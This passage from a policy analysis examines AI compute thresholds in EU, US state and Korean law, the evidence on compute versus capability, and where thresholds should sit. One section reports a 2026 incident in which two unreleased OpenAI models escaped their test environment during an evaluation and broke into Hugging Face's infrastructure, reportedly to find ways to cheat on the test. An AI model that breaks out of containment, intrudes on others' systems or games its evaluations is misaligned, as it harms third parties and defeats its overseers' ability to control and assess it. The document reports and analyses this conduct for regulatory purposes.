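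Lifland and colleagues want the bill to pass, and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they think companies could get around its definitions. The waiting period and the cap cover only models above 10^25, so a developer could do its research with models just below it. They believe algorithms have improved enough for a new model of that size to outperform older, larger ones. They also read the $1 billion figure as counting only research on models above 10^25, which would let a company lower its total by moving work to smaller models. A start-up that isn't subject to either limit could also do AI research with a large developer's newest model, and the large developer might then get the results.

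### Three invented developers

Three hypothetical companies show how differently these triggers work. The first is a laboratory with $2 billion in revenue and $3 billion in yearly research spending, whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. The second is a start-up with $10 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending, whose model took 2 × 10^26. The third is a firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The original developer used 3 × 10^25 operations to train that model, and the firm uses another 10^24 to fine-tune it.

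| Instrument | Rich laboratory, 5 × 10^25 | Start-up, 2 × 10^26 | Fine-tuning firm, 10^24 added to 3 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | full systemic-risk duties | full systemic-risk duties | no duties as a model provider |
| California, New York and Illinois | none | lighter duties | none |
| South Korea | none | safety duties, if the other two conditions hold | none |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | none | duties for its size tier | depends on rules for modified models |
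| AB 1 | covered | covered | probably not covered |
| SB 27 | covered | not covered | not covered |

A rich laboratory that trains a model with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations has no duties under the three state laws, because their revenue test applies only to companies that have already passed the compute test. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, was such a model. The EU would presume that the model has high-impact capabilities unless the laboratory proves otherwise. If the model is as capable as others that took 10^26 operations, the three state laws still won't cover it, though AB 1 would close that gap in California.

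The start-up has used four times as much compute as the rich laboratory. Renting chips for that much compute would have cost about $250 million at 2024 prices. The states nonetheless regulate the start-up lightly. It must publish the basic report and disclose critical safety incidents, but it needs no safety framework and, in Illinois, no audit. The penalty clauses in New York's act and Illinois's bill also cover only large frontier developers, so the start-up faces no civil penalty there for breaching its duties. In Europe it has the same duties as OpenAI or Google. That is the better result if its model is dangerous, but if the model is mediocre, the duties burden a small company for little benefit unless it rebuts the presumption.

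Almost none of these laws and bills cover the fine-tuning firm. Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider in their own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so the limit is 10^25, ten times what the firm used. The summary of the guidelines also gives a fixed limit for systemic-risk models of one-third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and the firm is below that too. If it passed the limit, it would take on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. A run of 10^24 operations costs around $1 million and is enough for substantial fine-tuning.

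The American rule is less clear when an open-weight model is close to the threshold. If the original developer used 9 × 10^25 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^25, the resulting model passes 10^26, because the laws add later fine-tuning to the original run. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, and on a literal reading neither company qualifies. The frontier model would then have no frontier developer responsible for it. Illinois's definition omits those words and refers to a person who trains a frontier model with enough compute, which leaves slightly more room to hold the second company responsible. SB 1047 dealt with this case by giving fine-tuners a separate threshold.

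Korea's rule for modified models depends less on compute. Eichen explains that once a model meets the three conditions, a company may become responsible for it by retraining at least a third of its parameters, changing its architecture, or fine-tuning it in a way that alters its scope or risks. Deploying the model in a new setting can also be enough if that expands its use. These criteria reflect risk better than compute does, since a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, but they make it harder for a company to know in advance whether a given change counts.

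### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 tested these laws. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, two unreleased OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI disclosed the incident itself.

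*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California officials, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's company tests probably don't explain this, because OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million. SB 53 also does not exempt models that a company uses only internally, since the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. The compute test could matter if either model was trained with less than 10^26 operations, but the phrase "reporting threshold" suggests that the incident did not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

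Three of that definition's four parts require harm. One covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their theft or modification, if this results in death or bodily injury. Another covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A third covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage meets none of these three.

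Only the fourth part requires no actual harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" are exempt. The OpenAI incident arguably qualifies, because the models escaped a controlled environment, and a test of hacking skill isn't necessarily designed to elicit deception of the people running it. But for the incident to be reportable, a regulator would have to agree that the escape involved deception, that the exemption did not apply and that the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

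If the incident definition was the obstacle, a lower compute threshold would not have made the incident reportable. The same would be true in New York and Illinois, which copied California's four-part definition. Both states will require reports within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, but only for incidents that meet the definition. California might still learn about similar events, because large frontier developers must regularly give the state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

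By contrast, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, and they note that OpenAI disclosed it to the EU's AI Office. Developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents, and their duties begin with pre-training, so a model can be covered before its release. Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident by kinds of harm, such as serious harm to property, and sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. However, Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable. The AI Office also had little power to enforce reporting in July, because its full enforcement powers were not due to begin until 2 August 2026.

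Korea's guidance comes closer to describing what happened. According to Eichen, its examples of safety incidents include major malfunctions and loss of control. Developers must report an incident within 24 hours, but only if it has a significant impact on life, safety or fundamental rights and the model meets all three Korean conditions.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, said Governor Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and signing the narrower SB 53. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as break-ins or access to confidential information, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had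 brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and reported that one expert thought making them compulsory could also help OpenAI keep its lead over competitors.

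## Does more training compute still mean a more capable model?

The case for compute thresholds depends on the claim that models with more training compute are more capable and therefore more dangerous. The claim still holds for models one developer builds at about the same time and in the same way. It has become unreliable when comparing models from different companies or years, because developers have found other ways to improve their models. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

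### Where the relationship still holds

Testing the claim requires a measure of capability that works for weak and strong models alike. A single benchmark can't provide one, because weak models score close to zero on a hard test and strong models all score close to 100% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. They assumed that a score depends on the gap between a model's capability, *C*, and a benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

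score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the scores. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

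To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation contains models of several sizes that Meta trained with the same methods and data. For each one they fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of training compute:

*C* = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

The slope, *k*, averaged 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. That is roughly the gap between GPT-4 and the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. Each further gain of that size takes another tenfold increase in compute.

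OpenAI's models give some support to the same conclusion. GPT-4.5 is larger than GPT-4o, and neither had special training in reasoning. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on the index, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4o. But the benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so the index is only an indirect measure of the dangerous abilities that worry legislators.

### Algorithmic efficiency

The other term in the formula, *b*, stands for everything that improves a model besides compute, such as a better design or better data. When *b* rises, a developer needs less compute to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues took *k* from the Llama models, used it to calculate *b* for other models, and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, where 0.168 is the value of *k*.

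At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. In two years, a model well below the European threshold could match one that is just above the American threshold today.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because *k* is. If compute contributes less to capability than the average suggests, better algorithms must explain more of the progress. The Llama 3.1 models have a low *k* and so imply much faster algorithmic improvement than the two earlier generations do.

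| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time for 10^26 to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (bottom of the range) | 10^26 | 10^26 | never |
| 4-fold (Llama 2) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20-fold (Llama 3.1) | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 50-fold (top of the range) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

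Ho and colleagues could not explain the Llama 3.1 result and were suspicious of it, but they saw no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the central estimates are fourfold and fivefold a year. Even a fourfold annual gain would reduce the compute needed for a given capability from 10^26 operations to the European threshold of 10^25 in less than two years.

Growth in compute has contributed almost as much to progress as better algorithms. Training compute for notable models has increased about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. With *k* at 0.168, that adds about 0.25 units of capability a year, compared with 0.30 from better algorithms. By this estimate, algorithms account for a little over half of progress. An outside guess in *My picture of the present in AI* is higher, at perhaps 60% or 80%.

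The calculation also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. Ho and colleagues point out that the compute needed might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too little data to check. If some methods work only in large training runs, thresholds will last longer than the table suggests. For example, a developer could use a technique that works only above 10^25 FLOP to cut a 10^26 run to 1.7 × 10^25, but not to 2.8 × 10^24.

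Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if much of the progress in algorithms depends on scale, it might slow sharply once developers could no longer increase their training compute. As evidence against this idea, Davidson mentions that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw no foreseeable bottlenecks to faster AI research. But that judgement is about AI research in general. Training models with the newest methods at many different scales would settle the question, but nobody has published such an experiment.

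### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, and a program checks the result. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. After many rounds, the model gets better at working through a problem in a long series of steps before it answers. Developers call models trained this way reasoning models.

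At first, this training produced large gains with little compute. In a 2025 essay with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI thought the extra training had probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although OpenAI had not published the figure. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when answering.

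Under the formula from Ho and colleagues, using 10% more compute for pre-training would have added about 0.016 units of capability. On their index, o1 is 0.51 units above GPT-4o, an unusually large gain that would otherwise have taken about twenty times the compute.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better-documented case. According to Epoch AI, its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the underlying model.

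Developers have since begun using much more compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated in the same essay that they were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every three to five months, and that it could soon make up most of the training compute of leading models. The American and European thresholds count that compute. But they give every operation the same weight, so a small amount of very productive reinforcement learning counts the same as slightly longer pre-training.

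Overall progress also sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The best score on Epoch AI's index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. According to a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The commenter suggests that Anthropic may have started using large-scale reinforcement learning later, while others credit AI coding agents for its acceleration. If the commenter is right, two companies with equal compute could have had quite different models in early 2025.

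### Similar loss, different capability

Recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic make it possible to look at pre-training separately from later training. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with the same data for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026).

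*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate loss using the example sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next word. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 25% gives 1.39. The tester repeats this for every token in a collection of text that the model did not see in training and takes the average, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

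Kaplan compared these losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives the figures.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
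| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. That gain must have come after pre-training. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower. A regulator who judged these models by pre-training alone would have worried most about GPT-4.5.

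The two companies' losses are not comparable, because each company used its own collection of text, and OpenAI's came from its own code. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models as they are available to the public, so small differences in score between the companies mean little. Neither problem affects the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3, since OpenAI made both.

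Pre-training still matters, and in 2026 it improved quickly. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that pre-training loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss then began to fall about seven times faster, at 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. Capability scores did not accelerate nearly as much, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026).

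Better algorithms are only one possible reason for the drop in loss. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then in 2026 combined larger training runs with the research it had accumulated. If so, extra compute explains part of the improvement. Raschka wanted to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate the two explanations, but OpenAI has not published the FLOP figures.

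Anthropic's 2026 models also show that lower loss does not always come with a higher capability score. Between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.237 and the capability score rose from 169.9 to 179.4. But an unreleased model from August had both a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) and a lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan thinks loss is a good research tool and a better guide to capability than total training compute, but a poor basis for a limit. A developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how it ends pre-training, because customers pay for the finished model, not its loss. A cap on pre-training might also push developers into heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could produce worse-behaved models. Kaplan and Pachocki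 both have a commercial interest in the choice of measure, but the figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 support the point that loss misses much of what makes a model capable.

### Inference compute

A developer or user can also improve a trained model's results by spending more compute on each answer, which doesn't change the training compute. The simplest way is to let the model write out more reasoning before it replies. Another is to generate many answers and keep the best. If a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If a program can recognise a correct solution, it can then pick out the successful attempt.

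Such gains can take little compute compared with training. By the formula in the first section, a model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × (5 × 10^10) × 100,000 = 10^16 operations to produce an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning. A thousand attempts would take 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of the American threshold. The A100 chip described earlier could perform that many operations in about nine hours at full speed.

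Tools raise capability in a similar way. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 did much better on tests when it could use tools, and that Anthropic's Claude Code makes a Claude model far better at programming by connecting it to other software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input.

Inference compute can only partly substitute for training. Repeated attempts do not help with a problem that the model never solves, and they help much less when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. A terrorist with a thousand candidate recipes for a pathogen would still have to find the one that works, whereas someone breaking into a computer learns at once whether an attempt succeeded. The gap in compute thresholds is therefore likely to matter more for hacking than for biological weapons.

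### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to copy a stronger "teacher". Ordinary pre-training gives a model a single correct next token, such as "chocolate". A teacher can supply its probabilities for every possible next token, perhaps 40% for "chocolate", 15% for "music" and so on. The student adjusts its parameters to match the whole list, so it learns more from each example. A developer without access to these probabilities can train the student on text the teacher wrote, which carries less information but still passes on some of the teacher's skills.

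DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, a student of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need only 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The ratio may not hold for today's models, since DistilBERT and its teacher were tiny by comparison. But Meta used distillation for the small and medium models in its Llama 4 family, and Epoch AI describes the practice as increasingly standard among leading developers.

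A distilled model requires compute to train the student, train the teacher, and generate the teacher's outputs. Epoch AI found that existing policies typically counted only the compute used to train the student. The uncounted compute can be large. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data with the stronger GPT-4o took compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget. The European guidelines, however, do count the compute used to generate such data.

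Distillation probably makes thresholds go out of date even faster than the sixfold estimate implies, because Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation. Distillation can quickly spread a capability to cheaper models and lower the cost of catching up, but some developer must first build a model that has that capability.

### Anthropic's compute disclosure

Kaplan also wrote in his post that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many had used far less, and that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models need. The totals include reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Kaplan and McCandlish are the first two names on the 2020 paper on scaling laws.

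Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability in recent years to better algorithms, and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A count of the operations in one training run leaves out the experiments and often much of the synthetic data.

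The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded the American threshold of 10^26, and guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26. But Nesov had earlier guessed a similar figure for the smaller Opus 4 models, and some of those now appear to have been below 10^26, so even a careful outsider could not tell whether they had crossed the threshold.

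In 2025 Anthropic had already told the researcher Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It added that future models would be much bigger, but many of them evidently stayed below that threshold.

OpenAI seems to have used much more compute than Anthropic to reach similar capability. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores 164. If Fable 5.1 was one of the models below 10^26, Astra took more than nine times as much compute for a two-point lead. If Fable 5.1 took the 3 × 10^26 that Nesov guessed for Fable 5, Astra still took about three times as much. The gap would be smaller if the Astra estimate,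 which comes from outsiders, is too high, as such estimates were for Anthropic.

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so they seem to fall outside California's requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model. The law would still cover Anthropic if it has trained, or intends to train, even one model above that threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

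### Hooker's critique and the best reply

Sara Hooker anticipated much of this when criticising compute thresholds in 2024. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Hooker argued that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and stressed that extra compute at inference can change a model's risk without adding to its training compute. Hooker has proved right that the relationship is unstable. The strongest evidence is that o1 and o3 improved so much on GPT-4o with almost no change in pre-training loss, and that Anthropic advanced the frontier with models trained on less than 10^26 FLOP.

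The best reply is to accept all of this and rely on the first-filter principle. Epoch AI takes this view and expects new capabilities to keep appearing first in the models that use the most compute. Three of the four mechanisms support that expectation. Reinforcement learning works best on a strong pre-trained model, extra inference amplifies abilities a model already has, and distillation needs a capable teacher model.

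Nesov's estimates also suggest that large training runs are still necessary. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the new methods of 2026 made training three times as efficient, a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it.

Anthropic's disclosure nevertheless weakens an important part of the reply. Defenders of thresholds expected existing capabilities to spread to models trained with less compute, but they expected new capabilities to appear first in models above the threshold. In 2026 some of the models that advanced the frontier were below the threshold that California, New York and Illinois had chosen. Compute may still be a useful way to rank models, and the threshold may just be in the wrong place. Epoch AI cautions that moving the threshold can correct for more efficient pre-training but probably not for the other changes in how developers build models, because nobody yet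 knows how much capability each kind of compute adds.

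## Where should a compute threshold sit, and how should it change over time?

After the veto of SB 1047, Dean Ball described a dilemma with fixed compute thresholds. Cheaper compute and growing budgets bring a growing number of harmless models above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it, while better algorithms let dangerous models stay below it, which is a reason to lower it. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that an unchanged threshold would miss powerful models trained efficiently while still covering older, inefficient ones.

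On the figures in the previous section, a regulator would have to raise the threshold about 4.3-fold a year to keep pace with the growth of training runs, but divide it by about six each year to keep covering the same level of capability. A threshold that starts at 10^26 operations would reach 1.8 × 10^27 after two years under the first policy and 2.8 × 10^24 under the second, more than 600 times lower. Reason Foundation uses a much slower estimate of algorithmic progress, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, but even then the two thresholds would be about 50-fold apart after two years.

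### Forecasts of how many models will qualify

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many released models would exceed fixed compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They started with total worldwide AI compute. One forecast had this growing 3.4-fold a year, while past training runs suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, for a central rate of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

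Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In data from 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90% of all training compute, and models in the next tenfold band took about 9%. They assumed that this pattern would continue. To set the size of the largest model, they let its share of the year's training compute vary between roughly 5% and 50%. At most two developers could train a model that big if it took 50%, compared with twenty if it took 5%. A computer then drew models at random from each size band until they used up its compute, counted those above each threshold, and repeated the process 1,000 times.

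| Threshold | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 10^25 | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| above 10^26 | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| above 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

These are running totals, with the 90% range in brackets. The number of new models above 10^25 also grows, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028 on the central estimate.

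Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from investment in the largest training run and reached a similar forecast. It projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between fully independent forecasts would be.

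Both forecasts count a different set of models from the one a law would cover. Some models will never be on sale in Europe, and Kumar and Manning were unsure whether video generators count as general-purpose under the AI Act. But they left out companies that modify someone else's model, and Epoch AI treated DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, as one model. The database also misses many smaller models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 operations, but only 156 of them qualified as notable.

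### The forecasts against events

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which fits the forecast of 45 by the end of that year. It put only two above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4, whose figure it labelled speculative. That October, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts still saw only a few models above 10^26, although other major laboratories would probably pass it soon. Growth in the number of the largest models has been near the low end of the forecast range. Kumar and Manning expected between zero and five models above 10^27 by the end of 2026, and the largest estimate in Epoch AI's database, for GPT-6 Astra, is just under 10^27.

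The totals for 2026 are harder to check, because developers keep their training compute secret and outsiders often infer it from benchmark scores. Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew and found that the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and 4.6 times too high for DeepSeek-V2. Efficient training makes a model score better than its compute suggests, so the method tends to overestimate the compute of the most efficient developers. Anthropic says that outsiders have made this mistake about Claude. Since most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, a count based on such estimates could easily include models that California's law does not cover.

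### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A relative threshold avoids steady growth in the number of models covered, so a regulator could plan its staffing more easily. In Kumar and Manning's version, the regulator would note the largest model to date and, for the next three months, cover any new model that exceeded it or came within a factor of ten. They forecast that this rule would cover about 15 new models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35 and no upward trend. Narrowing the band to a factor of about three would reduce the central estimate to seven or eight a year.

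The drawback is that a model can escape coverage without being any safer. Suppose the largest run is GPT-6 Astra's, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. The threshold is a tenth of that, 9.4 × 10^25, so a model trained with 2 × 10^26 is well above it. If the largest run grows 4.3-fold over the next year, the threshold rises to about 4 × 10^26. Another company could then repeat the 2 × 10^26 run and have no obligations, although its model would be as dangerous as the one the law covered a year earlier. In practice it would probably be more dangerous, because with a sixfold gain in efficiency, 2 × 10^26 operations would achieve what 1.2 × 10^27 did the year before, which is more than Astra used.

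This could have happened in 2025. Grok-3 would have pushed a relative threshold up to 4.6 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-4.5 above that figure and Claude 3.7 Sonnet below it, yet Claude scored slightly higher on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The compute estimate for Claude and the comparison of scores are both rough, but the example also shows how one company's unusually large run can release its competitors from their obligations. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may not have disclosed.

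Kumar and Manning think the choice depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. The second view has some merit because society is unprepared for a new capability but can improve its defences later. For example, software companies can use last year's models to find and repair the flaws that attackers would use those models to exploit. But instructions for making a pathogen remain just as effective a year later. A relative threshold is therefore better suited to requiring early notice of unprecedented training runs than to requiring safeguards against misuse.

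### Anthropic's 10^25 and Sacks's objection

When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it called the law's 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for models from large developers. Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that Anthropic proposed the lower threshold because 10^26 can miss highly capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than most other developers, McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect it more than them, and considers that reasonable.

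McCandlish blamed reliance on the compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside the law, but the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident is the more likely reason. McCandlish also acknowledged that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training figures, so it is unclear how Anthropic would know that OpenAI's two models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

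David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, thinks a threshold of 10^25 operations is far too low. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that an Anthropic-written bill circulating in Congress had some potentially reasonable ideas but would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that smaller developers would struggle to absorb the costs, which would help their richer competitors.

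The largest training runs use about a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's figure for Astra is 94 times the threshold, and *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that the biggest models of 2026 are plausibly the first able to make full use of 10^27 operations. But a law about dangerous capabilities should base its threshold on the smallest run that can produce a frontier model, and Anthropic has advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than ten times the proposed threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers would close a tenfold gap in about 15 months, so even 10^25 could be too high by 2028.

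Sacks's claim about who can afford such a run is better supported. At the 2024 prices given earlier, 10^25 operations cost between $7 million and $12.5 million. If compute per dollar has kept doubling every 2.1 years, the cost is now roughly $3 million to $5.5 million. Epoch AI's 2025 list already included models from 12 developers, among them the start-ups Mistral and Inflection.

A company-size test addresses most of this objection. Anthropic's proposal concerns large developers, and under a revenue test like California's, a start-up could train any number of models above 10^25 without taking on the heavier duties. Legislators can also adjust the size test separately from the compute threshold. California's legislators raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million while considering SB 53, in response to opponents, according to the California State Assembly.

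The size test has two problems. First, many established technology companies have more than $500 million in revenue and could spend $5 million on a model far behind the frontier. A revenue test would not exempt them, so Sacks's remark about Silicon Valley still has some force. A test based on frontier research spending, like the one in SB 27, would exempt them. Second, a small company may build a dangerous model, and lowering the compute threshold would not help if the size test exempts the developer.

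California may move away from such exemptions. In November 2026 the state released recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow and for independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If legislators adopted these recommendations, every AI company would have some duties, and a compute threshold could still determine which companies have additional ones.

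### Who should change the number?

A threshold fixed in a statute is predictable, and changing it requires a vote by elected legislators, but it is slow to correct. An earlier version of California's SB 53 included a faster method, which would have allowed the Attorney General to update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. The California State Assembly explained that this would let the law respond to advances in technology. Legislators later replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

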